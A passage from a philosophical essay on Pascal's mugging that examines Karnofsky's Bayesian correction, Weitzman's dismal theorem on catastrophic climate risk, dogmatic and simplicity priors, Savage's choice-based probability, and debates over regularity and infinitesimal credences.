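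| Claimed value *X* | Value after Karnofsky's correction | 0.01 percent of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

A large enough claim overcomes even a 99.99 percent discount. Under Karnofsky's correction, by contrast, a threat to harm a hundred people gets less weight than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people gets almost none.

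This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If σ stayed at 10, the corrected value would be *X*/101, and the mugger could raise it as high as he liked. Larger claims produce smaller corrected values only if σ grows faster than the square root of *X*, which is a reasonable assumption about someone who can name any number he wants. With σ equal to *X*, he is only about 1.6 times as likely to claim *X* when the act is worth *X* as when it is worth nothing, so his claim hardly changes the prior.

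### Heavier tails

The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its center. Economists and statisticians often call a tail thin if its probabilities fall at least exponentially fast, and heavy or fat if they fall more slowly. The normal distribution has very thin tails. Its height at 10 standard deviations from the center is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its height at the center, and at 1,000 standard deviations the ratio is about 10 to the power −217,147.

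In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need correcting but denied, without explaining why, that the right prior for the mugger's case is normal or log-normal. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord seemed to think, and that most of his own argument did not depend on it.

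The correction does survive many changes to the prior. Keep the normal errors with σ equal to *X*, but let the prior be any distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The corrected value still approaches 1/*X* as *X* grows, even if the prior's tails are heavy. The trouble begins when the variance is infinite. Suppose the prior is symmetric and the probability of a value beyond *x* in either direction falls as 1/*x*ᵃ:

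| Exponent *a* | Corrected value of a large claim *X* |
|---|---|
| More than 2 | Falls as 1/*X* |
| Between 1 and 2 | Falls as 1/*X*ᵃ⁻¹ |
| Exactly 1 | Levels off |
| Less than 1 | Grows as *X*¹⁻ᵃ |

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has an exponent of 1. In its standard form, it gives claims of 1, 10 and 1,000 corrected values of 0.55, 0.89 and 0.95, and no larger claim gets a noticeably higher value. If the probability falls as 1/√(1 + *x*) instead, a claim of 1,000 has a corrected value of about 22 and a claim of a million about 670. Priors like these two fail the convergence condition, so the act has no defined expected value before the agent hears the claim. It has one afterwards only because the normal error curve makes it practically impossible that the mugger has greatly understated the truth.

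GiveWell's post adds that the analysis also works for log-normal distributions if we apply it to logarithms. But the error is then a multiple of the true value, so the result can fail. Suppose the standard deviation is one order of magnitude for the value of acts and three for the error in an estimate. The formula divides the logarithm of the claim by 1 + 3² = 10, so a claim of a googol is reduced to a median of 10¹⁰, which is still enough to make the agent pay. As in Russell's model of modest estimates, the mugger can overcome the correction by promising more. To stop him, the error must grow on the logarithmic scale too, so that a claim of a googol could easily be too high by a factor of a googol. That seems a reasonable assumption about the mugger, but it is a judgment the agent cannot derive from the spread in the value of her past acts.

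### What a finite record can show

Past experience is little evidence of which kind of tail is right. Suppose an agent knows the value of a million past acts, all of which fit a normal curve perfectly. It could still be that one act in a billion draws its value from the distribution whose tail falls as 1/√(1 + *x*), and the rest from the normal curve. A million acts would then have a 99.9 percent chance of including none of the unusual ones, so her record would almost certainly look the same. Yet if this description is correct, a claim of about 2 × 10¹⁸ is worth one unit. If she gives the description a credence of one in a thousand, the mugger has to claim a million times more, which he can do just as easily.

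She also has to decide which acts belong in the record. Karnofsky admits that "reference classes are debatable". We might compare a charity that treats children for worms with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody has good averages for any of them. One reader of the post calculated how the assumed spread among charities affects the estimated cost of saving a life. He assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity at about the 95th percentile. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

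The mugger's case is harder, because nobody has any record of gifts to beings from outside our simulation. Comparing his offer with ordinary gifts to strangers assumes that he is probably an ordinary stranger. Karnofsky prefers an intuitive prior, which he thinks draws on much more information than he could put into a formula. Intuition may well be better than a formula at judging charities, but it too has developed only from ordinary cases.

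An agent who starts with a simplicity prior cannot reach Karnofsky's prior by accumulating experience. De Blanc's worlds match the past and then deliver an enormous utility, so no evidence counts against them. She would need to start with a prior that already gives these worlds very little weight, so Karnofsky's proposal is closer to a dogmatic prior than his appeal to "life experience" suggests.

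### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in ordinary statistics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he considers a society that does not know how far climate change will reduce its future consumption. Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of present consumption. Under a standard utility function, one more unit of consumption is worth *C* to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. With the common choice of η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

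He asks how much present consumption the society should give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Ignoring any discount for time, the answer is the expected value of *C* to the power −η. If η = 2 and the logarithm of *C* is normally distributed with mean 0 and a known standard deviation *s*, this expected value is e to the power 2*s*². It is about 7.4 when *s* is 1 and about 10⁸⁷ when *s* is 10, so it grows very quickly with *s* but remains finite.

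Now suppose the society has to learn *s* from *n* past observations. Weitzman starts with a prior proportional to 1/*s*ᵏ for some number *k*, because only a prior of this form does not depend on the unit of measurement. After the observations, credence in large values of *s* falls in proportion to 1/*s*ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Averaging the normal curves over these credences gives a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but has heavy tails. With 30 observations and *k* = 1, the probability of a result more than two standard deviations below the mean is 2.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent under a normal curve. For a result more than ten standard deviations below, it is about 1 in 40 billion, compared with 1 in 10²³.

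The expected value is now infinite, because e to the power 2*s*² eventually outgrows any fixed power of *s*. Suppose *n* + *k* is 100. The product of 1/*s*¹⁰⁰ and e to the power 2*s*² is about 10⁻¹³ at *s* = 10, but about 10²¹⁷ at *s* = 20. With more observations, the exponential overtakes the power of *s* at a larger value of *s*, but no finite number of observations makes the expected value finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

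Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out its assumptions:

- Relative risk aversion, which is η in the example, stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.
- The logarithm of consumption has a distribution with a known center and an unknown scale *s*.
- The prior for *s* falls as a power of *s*, and the society has finitely many observations.

The distribution does not have to be normal. It could even have a limited range, provided nobody knows how wide it is. Millner credits Michael Schwarz with proving in 1999 that the tails are heavy, and John Geweke with showing in 2001 that the expected value is infinite for some distributions. Weitzman combined the two results and applied them to climate policy.

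A different prior for *s* could prevent the divergence, but in the normal case with η = 2, it would have to fall faster than roughly e to the power −2*s*². Weitzman objects that the answer would then depend on how fast the chosen prior fell, and the observations cannot determine that rate.

The theorem bears on Karnofsky's proposal because an agent who learns from experience how much her acts vary in value has only finitely many acts to learn from. Karnofsky allowed either a normal or a log-normal prior. If the values are normal with an unknown spread, the agent's prior should be a Student-t distribution. With more than a few observations, its variance is finite, so her corrected value for a large unsupported claim still falls as 1/*X*. If the *logarithms* of the values are normal with an unknown spread, the expected value of an act is infinite even before anyone makes a claim, by the same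 calculation as Weitzman's.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not conclude that society should pay an infinite price. He set a floor under consumption, *D*, below which he treats society as dead, and so limited how valuable an extra unit could become. To choose the floor, he used a number λ modeled on the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade consumption against small risks of death. For η = 2, the floor is

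*D* = 1/(1 + λ).

For an individual, λ is very roughly 100 times annual consumption, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of present consumption. For the survival of civilization, λ might be much higher. Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000, society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 100, the same calculation gives about 33 percent.

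In the formal version of the theorem, the value of a guaranteed extra unit grows without limit as λ increases, however many observations the society has. Enough observations make the extreme tail unimportant for a fixed λ, but a larger λ would make it decisive again, and Weitzman thinks we have little idea how large λ should be. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is.

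He thinks some catastrophes are harder to assess than others. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to estimate the chance of a large impact fairly well, whereas greenhouse gases may never have entered the atmosphere this fast before. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### Replies to the theorem

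William Nordhaus, another climate economist, doubted that the tail is heavy enough. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that scientists know about the climate mainly from physical principles and do not start from a prior that ignores them. Using ice-core records from the last 400,000 years, he argues that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated such a limit and replied that the damage from those temperatures would still be almost completely unknown.

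Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the chance that output falls below a fraction *c* of its former level shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵃ, the expected value of an extra unit is finite whenever *a* is greater than η. For falls of more than 15 percent, he estimated *a* at about 4.2, well above the usual η of 2. For falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so the data on the worst disasters do not establish whether the expected value is finite, even at η = 2. The data also include no global collapse of the kind that worries Weitzman.

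His other objection is to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 10 to the power −1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows what happens when the value of an extra unit has an upper limit. He compares two distributions for future warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. The heavy-tailed one gives a 1.7 percent chance of at least 20°C, and the thin-tailed one a chance of 0.0045 percent. Warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*, so with η = 2 an extra unit is worth (1 + *T*)². Pindyck then supposes that this value stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these expected values:

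| Value stops rising at | Heavy tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 20°C | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Never | Infinite | 13.0 |

If the limit comes at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention, because it gives more probability to moderate warming. Pindyck concludes that economists have paid too much attention to whether the tail is heavy. But the same figures also support Weitzman. With a heavy tail, raising the limit from 10°C to 20°C adds more than 60 percent to the answer, and raising the limit to 100°C would increase it to about 63. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is correct.

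Other critics argued that the infinity has little bearing on policy. Millner reports that John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that Weitzman's result concerns the value of the *first* extra unit sent to the future. If that unit is infinitely valuable, society should send more than a tiny amount, but once it has guaranteed future generations some consumption, the value of the next unit is finite. The best policy can therefore require a society to give up much less than everything it has.

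Millner replies that nobody can guarantee consumption in a world with a changing climate. Spending to lower emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe but may never rule one out. He considers a model in which consumption and the probability density of warming by *T* degrees both fall as 1/*T*². If no amount of spending makes the tail thinner, expected welfare diverges under every policy once η is above 1.5.

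Millner thinks only the objections to the utility function succeed. A broader family of utility functions gives an extra unit of consumption a finite value even when consumption is zero, and this makes expected welfare finite despite the heavy tail. Someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which Millner regards as partly an ethical question. He also shows that combining people's preferences may not answer that question, since a society's welfare function can be unbounded even if every member's utility is bounded.

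That reply helps less against the mugger. Consumption cannot fall below zero, so it is natural to assume a worst case and argue about how bad it is. But the mugger can always add more lives, and for someone who values each additional life equally, the stakes have no limit. She needs a prior that falls fast enough at stakes far beyond anything she has observed, and she has to justify it by something other than her observations.

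## Whether a prior can be justified by the decisions it leads to

An agent who cannot determine the prior she needs from her observations might choose one for practical reasons. Under many priors, remote possibilities dominate all her decisions or leave her expected utilities undefined. She could avoid both problems by starting with a prior that makes enormous effects of her acts improbable enough, solely because she cannot decide sensibly otherwise. Such a prior is a dogmatic prior. Branwen reasons similarly in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, choosing how fast probability should fall by comparing the decisions that different rates lead to.

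A dogmatic prior still lets an agent act on small chances. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better candidate would give each of 10 million people one extra happy day. Voting then brings one happy day in expectation. If a voter's prior for having that much influence is 1 in 10 million, she needs only about 23 bits of evidence to overcome it, and what she knows about elections can easily provide that. The mugger offers no comparable evidence, and under a dogmatic prior, Pascal's inability to rule out his story is not enough to make paying worthwhile.

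### The charge of motivated reasoning

Suppose Pascal tells the mugger that the probability of his delivering *N* days is below 1/*N*², and gives as his only reason that a higher figure might cost him his wallet. The objection to this has three premises:

- Credences should answer to evidence, or at least to considerations that bear on what is true.
- Decisions should follow from credences and utilities, so nobody should adjust a credence to reach a decision she prefers.
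- The only case for a dogmatic prior is that other priors lead to decisions we dislike.

If all three are true, Pascal is guilty of motivated reasoning. He is like a gambler who wants a coin to favor heads, and so starts out expecting 90 percent heads, as firmly as if he had already seen a billion tosses. After a million tosses come out half heads and half tails, he still expects heads 89.96 percent of the time, and he will keep losing money to anyone who bets on tails. The gambler can at least see his losses, whereas Pascal never finds out what would have happened if he had paid.

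Hanson and Karnofsky would deny that the only case for such a prior is practical. Hanson appeals to the rarity of influential positions and Karnofsky to life experience, and neither mentions a wish to refuse. Someone who adopts a dogmatic prior on purely practical grounds must instead answer the objection by denying either that a prior needs reasons that bear on truth or that credences always come before decisions.

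### The comparison with Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. It is hard to support with evidence without already assuming it, but nobody could learn from experience without some such preference.

An agent who wants to assume nothing about 100 coin tosses might give all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails the same probability. If the first 99 tosses land heads, only two sequences are still possible, one ending in heads and the other in tails. They started with equal probabilities, so her credence in heads on the last toss is 1/2. In a longer series, she would learn nothing about the next toss even from a million heads in a row.

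She can learn if she starts by favoring some patterns. If she gives 1 percent of her credence to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and spreads the rest evenly over the sequences, then after 99 heads the odds in favor of that hypothesis are about 6 × 10²⁷ to 1. Or she might assume that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, with every chance equally likely. Her credence in another head is then 100/101, or about 99 percent. But this assumption prevents her from noticing other patterns. If the tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads, she will have seen 50 heads and 49 tails, and her credence in heads on the last toss will be 51/101, although the next toss in the pattern is tails.

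The past success of simple laws is a reason to rely on them tomorrow only if we already expect the future to continue the past in some simple way. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a widespread view among Bayesian philosophers that a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can justify these assumptions absolutely. Machine learning researchers have similarly concluded that any algorithm that learns well in some situations must fail in others.

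The defense of a dogmatic prior resembles the defense of a preference for simple laws. We have to learn about the world, and we cannot do so without some preference among hypotheses. We also have to make decisions, and if utility is unbounded, we cannot do so sensibly without a prior against enormous effects. If our need to learn justifies preferring simple laws, our need to make decisions should also justify doubting that our acts have enormous effects.

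However, the need to learn does not single out Occam's razor, because many odd priors also permit learning. Suppose an agent favors simple hypotheses with one exception. She gives half her credence to the hypothesis that a coin will land heads 99 times and tails every time after that, and 1 percent to the hypothesis that it always lands heads. After 99 heads, she thinks tails about 50 times as likely as heads. If the coin lands heads again, she drops the odd hypothesis and expects the same as agents who made no exception, so she has learned as well as they have apart from one bad prediction.

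Dogmatic priors leave the same kind of choice open. Suppose one agent's prior for being able to save exactly *N* lives falls as 1/*N*³, and another's falls as 1/*N*⁴. Both expect to save only a finite number of lives, and both will refuse the mugger if he names a large enough number. But the agent with the steeper prior needs about 33 more bits of evidence than the other to accept that an asteroid survey could save ten billion people. Wanting to refuse the mugger is not a reason to prefer either prior.

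The comparison has a deeper weakness, because a dogmatic prior can't be defended the way the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction. He didn't try to prove that induction works. He allowed that nature might be too irregular for any method to predict, but argued that if any method can succeed, induction will. Sterkenburg reports that Reichenbach's own version of the argument was not convincing in the end. Still, an argument of this type would give a reason connected with truth, because it would show that where induction fails, no other method would have worked either. But if Bostrom's mugger is honest, Pascal's dogmatic prior leads him to refuse and miss 10¹⁸ happy days that a less dogmatic person would have gained.

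An agent can also do without a dogmatic prior more easily than she can do without inductive assumptions. If she cannot decide sensibly without the prior, she could limit her utilities or ignore the smallest probabilities instead, whereas an agent with no inductive assumptions cannot learn.

### Whether the simplicity prior has a better justification

An independent justification for preferring simplicity would not support a prior whose only justification is practical. Solomonoff's theorem about prediction seems to provide an independent justification, since it is natural to conclude from the success of his prior that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

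Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the conclusion of this reasoning only restates its assumption. The theorem applies to "effective" sources of data, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter later proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that spread their credence over all effective sources, using effective weights. The argument for Occam's razor therefore shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Any Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses can likewise show that her predictions are reliable if her own assumptions hold.

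Giving the true hypothesis some initial weight limits how badly an agent can predict, whether or not that hypothesis is simple. Suppose she gets −log₂ *q* penalty points each time she gives probability *q* to what then happens. She gets one point for a prediction of 1/2 and none for a correct prediction made with certainty. If she initially gave a hypothesis a weight of *w*, her prior gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. However long the sequence, her total is therefore at most log₂(1/*w*) points higher than that of someone who believed the hypothesis from the start. If *w* is 1/100, the difference is at most about 6.6 points. The same limit applies to "always heads" and to "heads 99 times, then tails" if she gave them the same weight.

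These priors can be defined without favoring short programs. According to Sterkenburg, we could replace the fair coin that generates the computer's program with one that produces a 1 nine times in ten, and we would still get the same class of priors by varying the choice of computer. With the biased coin, a program of twenty 1s would have a probability of about 12 percent, while a program of ten 0s, which is half as long, would have a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

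The remaining assumption, that the source is effective, is hard to defend as a claim about nature. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, the limits computability places on statisticians do not apply to nature. A more promising idea is that they apply to us, because any prediction method we can actually use is a program. One could then recommend, in the spirit of Reichenbach, a method that does about as well as any program could.

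The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can be such a method. For any program that predicts coin tosses, one can build a sequence by always choosing a result to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. The program never does better than guessing on this sequence, but a second program can generate it and so predict it perfectly. An endless run of heads is such a sequence for the agent who gave every sequence the same probability. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to the Solomonoff prior, but only because no program can compute that prior.

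It also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But in a language whose basic instructions include the switch from zeros to ones, the program that switches may be shorter, and a prior based on that language may favor a one as the next digit.

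Supporters of the Solomonoff prior reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any two such priors almost certainly come to agree, because neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Supporters also reply that programs can approximate these priors. Neth argues that nobody can rely on both replies. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The two approximations can then disagree forever, and shared evidence may even drive them toward complete disagreement. Supporters could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, of the kind the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid.

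Neth doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable credences, which counts against the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting the uncomputable credences one really has. Sterkenburg also objects that, with a suitable choice of universal computer, *every* computable method counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior, so the advice to approximate it does not rule out any of them.

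An agent with a simplicity prior therefore cannot dismiss a dogmatic prior merely because it rests on an assumption that nobody has justified. But the agent cannot dismiss the gambler's prior about his coin for that reason either, so this gives little reason to adopt a dogmatic prior.

### Probabilities as descriptions of choices

The charge of motivated reasoning assumes that Pascal first has a credence and then makes a decision. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) instead defined probability in terms of choices. He imagines a man who has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. You offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, then by Savage's definition it is more probable *to him* that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Savage hoped the definition would agree with ordinary usage,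 but he wanted readers to judge it by what it contributes to the theory of decision.

Comparisons with coin tosses turn such choices into probabilities. If Pascal would rather stake a prize on 1,000 heads in a row than on the mugger's honesty, his probability that the mugger is honest is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. On Savage's account, this figure describes how Pascal chooses between bets, and the charge of motivated reasoning does not apply because he has no earlier opinion that he could have distorted.

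Savage argues that probabilities that describe choices can also guide them, because his theory is a code of consistency. He gives the example of a person who considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. If all the results are equally probable, four or five heads have a probability of 6/32 and heads on the first two tosses 8/32, so the person must revise these judgments. Savage admits that his postulates do not determine how.

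Pascal has a similar problem if he refuses Bostrom's offer, values every happy day equally and gives the mugger one chance in 10¹⁶. Savage observes that people in this position give up the opinions they feel less sure of, although he knew of no way to make that distinction precise. Most people are much surer that they should keep the wallet than that the probability is 10⁻¹⁶ rather than 10⁻³⁰, so they can reasonably give up the first figure. But someone who is less sure that every happy day counts equally could change her utilities instead.

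Under Savage's view, Pascal cannot choose a new probability for every decision. One of Savage's postulates is that the size of a prize does not affect which event a person would stake it on. It would be strange to switch a bet from one egg to another because the prize had fallen from a dollar to a penny. A prior that Pascal adopts because of enormous stakes therefore also applies to his smallest bets.

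The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* could lose money this way. She rejects well-supported equations because they would let people alive today affect a googolplex others. If an experiment next week could settle the matter, she should be willing to bet a thousand dollars to win one that the equations are wrong, even if all her colleagues expect her to lose. Branwen makes a related complaint about Hanson's penalty in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. Because so many people will live in the future, the penalty suggests that we should start by giving humanity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of doing anything about global warming. Evidence can overcome a penalty of that size, but Branwen thinks the starting point is far too pessimistic.

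Savage's theory also fits badly with unbounded utility. It requires a person to rank every act that assigns consequences to states of the world, including acts that no one could offer her. One such act is a St. Petersburg game with prizes in happy days. If she values each day equally, the game has infinite expected utility, whatever probability she gives to a mugger's promise. Savage felt that, "theological questions aside", no act has infinite utility, and he noted that postulating this amounts to assuming that utility is bounded. An agent who wants to combine a dogmatic prior with unbounded utility must weaken the theory, for example by ranking only the acts she thinks she might face.

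For someone who wants her credences to track the truth, the greatest drawback is that Savage's postulates rule out so little. The gambler who still expects heads 89.96 percent of the time satisfies them all. Savage accepted that honest people who talk freely with one another may still disagree, and not always because of errors in reasoning.

But a person who wonders whether the mugger is telling the truth seems to be asking about the mugger, not about which bets she would take. Savage did not deny that people have opinions that show up only in what they say, but he set them aside as irrelevant to his main interest. If Pascal has such an opinion, he can still ask whether his reasons for it bear on whether it is true, and he is again open to the charge of motivated reasoning. If he has none, he can defend his refusal to pay as consistent, but he cannot show that an equally consistent neighbor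 who has a different prior and hands over her wallet has made a mistake.

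## Whether every possibility must have a probability above zero

Savage's postulates allow Pascal to assign a probability of exactly zero to the mugger having the powers he claims. Many philosophers favor a stricter rule, regularity, which requires every possibility to have a probability above zero. Pascal needed to assign zero to the hypothesis that the mugger will play a St. Petersburg game with happy days as prizes, and regularity would forbid that too.

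What regularity requires depends on what counts as possible. In *Staying Regular?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek first considers logical possibility. The sentence "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but anyone who understands it can see that it is false, so a credence of zero seems reasonable. David Lewis's version concerns metaphysical possibility, or what is true in some possible world, and applies to an agent who has not yet learned anything. Hájek objects that there is a possible world with no thinking beings, and that no thinking being should give any credence to living in it. *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* rejects both versions as norms of rationality.

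Other versions of regularity depend on the agent's beliefs or evidence. Doxastic regularity requires her to have a positive credence in anything she is not certain is false, and evidential regularity requires the same for anything her evidence does not rule out. If Pascal is already certain that the mugger is lying, doxastic regularity lets him keep his credence in the mugger's powers at zero. Evidential regularity requires him to raise it, because nothing he has seen rules those powers out.

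### The argument from learning

The main argument for regularity is that an agent with a credence of zero can never change her mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reconstructs it from remarks by Lewis and Brian Skyrms:

1. If a hypothesis has probability zero, so does the hypothesis together with any piece of evidence.
2. When an agent learns some evidence, her new credence in the hypothesis is her old conditional credence in it given that evidence.
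3. That conditional credence is the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence.
4. For anything a reasonable agent regards as possible, some evidence would give her a high credence in it.

The first three premises imply that a credence of zero stays at zero whenever the evidence had a positive probability. Ben, for example, still gave the mugger's claim zero credence after twenty correctly called coin tosses. The fourth premise implies that a reasonable agent is never in Ben's position, so her credence in anything she regards as possible is above zero.

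Easwaran rejects the formula in the third premise. It divides by the prior probability of the evidence, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. Karl Popper and others have proposed theories that take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. In these theories, evidence that had probability zero can raise a hypothesis from zero to any credence. One objection is that people never learn such evidence, since it usually involves infinitely precise measurements. Easwaran answers that, in that case, it isn't stubborn to withhold belief from a hypothesis that only such evidence could support.

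This is a good defense of zero credences about infinitely precise quantities, but it does not help Ben. A hole opening in the sky would persuade many people that the mugger has unusual powers. But seeing one has a positive probability, if only because Ben might hallucinate it, so even in Popper's theory his credence in the powers would stay at zero after he saw the hole.

### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

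Suppose a dart with an infinitely fine point lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. For every positive whole number *n*, the midpoint lies inside an interval of width 1/*n*, so the probability of hitting it is at most 1/*n*. Zero is the only ordinary number that satisfies this for every *n*, so the midpoint has probability zero even though the dart could land on it.

Some points must have probability zero even if the dart is more likely to hit certain parts of the line. At most two points can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. You could list every point with a positive probability by going through these groups in turn. But the points on a line are uncountable, so no list can include them all. Easwaran gives a more realistic example, the exact value of a physical constant, which measurements can only narrow down to a range.

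Lewis and Skyrms replied that credences do not have to be ordinary real numbers. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson had shown how to extend the real numbers to the hyperreals. These include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/*n* for every ordinary whole number *n*. The probability that the dart lands on the midpoint could then be infinitesimal.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even infinitesimals cannot give every possibility a probability above zero. In his example, which Easwaran describes, someone tosses two fair coins once a second forever, starting the second coin one second after the first. Let *p* be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin also has probability *p* of always landing heads, because its tosses form the same kind of series. From its second toss onward, the first coin's tosses happen at the same moments as the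 second coin's, so they too have probability *p* of all landing heads. For the first coin always to land heads, its first toss must also land heads, which halves the probability. So *p* = *p*/2, and the only solution is zero, even among the hyperreals.

Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that a principle about shifting a series of tosses fails here, not regularity. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, answers that Howson is describing the mathematical sets that represent the tosses, which may differ in structure even though the physical events are alike in every way that should matter. If Parker is right, a supporter of regularity has to accept that the probability of an endless run of heads depends on when the tossing starts.

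Hájek describes the dispute as an "arms race". If the dart lands on a line of hyperreal numbers, even the infinitesimals are too large for the probability of a single point, and supporters of regularity need a richer number system. In *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality*, Alexander Pruss proved that no regular assignment exists when the possibilities sufficiently outnumber the available values. Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, showed that none exists even when there are only as many possibilities as values, if every set of possibilities must have a probability. Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that we may choose the numbers after we know which possibilities we want to measure, and some system of hyperreals will always be large enough. So regularity can hold for any given set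 of possibilities, but no single number system works for all of them.

Easwaran doubts that anyone could have an infinitesimal credence. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on the physical facts and that real numbers can describe all those facts. Some function would then have to turn real numbers into one particular infinitesimal. Standard set theory cannot prove that such a function exists without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections exist without saying how to make them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the relation between brains and credences is that complicated.

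He prefers to give the midpoint a credence of zero and distinguish it from a contradiction in another way, for example by noting that the agent still considers it possible. The distinction also matters for decisions. Hájek compares receiving nothing with receiving a million dollars only if the dart hits the midpoint. Both options have an expected utility of zero, but the second is better because it might pay and costs nothing. By the same reasoning, Ben can accept the mugger's offer if it is free and refuse it if it costs anything. However, *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows that several claims of this kind about credence and confidence conflict with a plausible view of how rational agents may rank the outcomes of a lottery over all the whole numbers.

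### Worlds with infinite rewards

If the dart example shows that some possibilities may have a credence of zero, Pascal is not irrational merely for assigning zero to something possible. But the example gives him no reason to assign zero to the mugger's claim in particular. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio 2022) makes a similar point about the exact length of a table. Uncountably many lengths are possible, so some must get zero, but without evidence about the table, no particular length has to, because an agent could give positive credences to any countable collection of them.

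The mugger's possible promises are countable, since there is one for each whole number of days. So are all the hypotheses that anyone could state in a finite number of English words. Pascal can therefore give each of them a probability above zero without the total exceeding one. The midpoint gets zero because it is one of uncountably many equally likely points on the line, and that reason does not apply to the mugger's honesty.

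Pascal's reason for choosing zero has to be the effect a positive credence would have on his decisions. If an act has any positive real probability of bringing an infinite reward, and no chance of an infinite loss, its expected utility is infinite. A St. Petersburg game has the same effect, even though each of its prizes is finite. An agent with unbounded utility who gives a positive real credence to every hypothesis she can state will therefore have acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. To avoid this, she has to give some of those hypotheses zero credence, put a limit on utility, or stop deciding by expected utility.

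An infinitesimal credence can still produce an infinite expected reward. Suppose the reward is *H* days, where *H* is an infinite hyperreal number, and the credence is 1/*H*. The expected reward is then one day, which seems manageable. But if the mugger offers *H*² days and the credence stays the same, the expected reward is *H* days. To avoid this, Pascal needs a rule that lowers his infinitesimal credences as the infinite promises grow.

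Giving zero probability to an infinite reward is less stubborn than giving zero probability to the mugger's powers. Suppose an agent's credence that an afterlife, if there is one, would last at least *n* years is 1/*n*². She then gives no credence to its lasting forever, but some to its lasting longer than any finite number of years. If she has been in heaven for a million years, she will expect about another million, and after a billion years, about another billion. She will never have an experience that shows she was wrong to rule out eternity, because everything she has seen will also fit a heaven that ends later.

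Assigning probability zero causes her a bigger problem if a scientific theory implies that her acts could have infinite effects. She can accept that the universe is infinite and still give no credence to the idea that she can affect infinitely much of it. But suppose physicists find strong evidence that a civilization could survive forever, and that ours will do so only if it avoids a war this century. She must then either reject the theory, whatever the evidence for it, or be certain that nothing she does could affect the chance of war. The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* could at least have accepted her colleague's equations after a googol bits of evidence.

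### Which worlds a prior can cover

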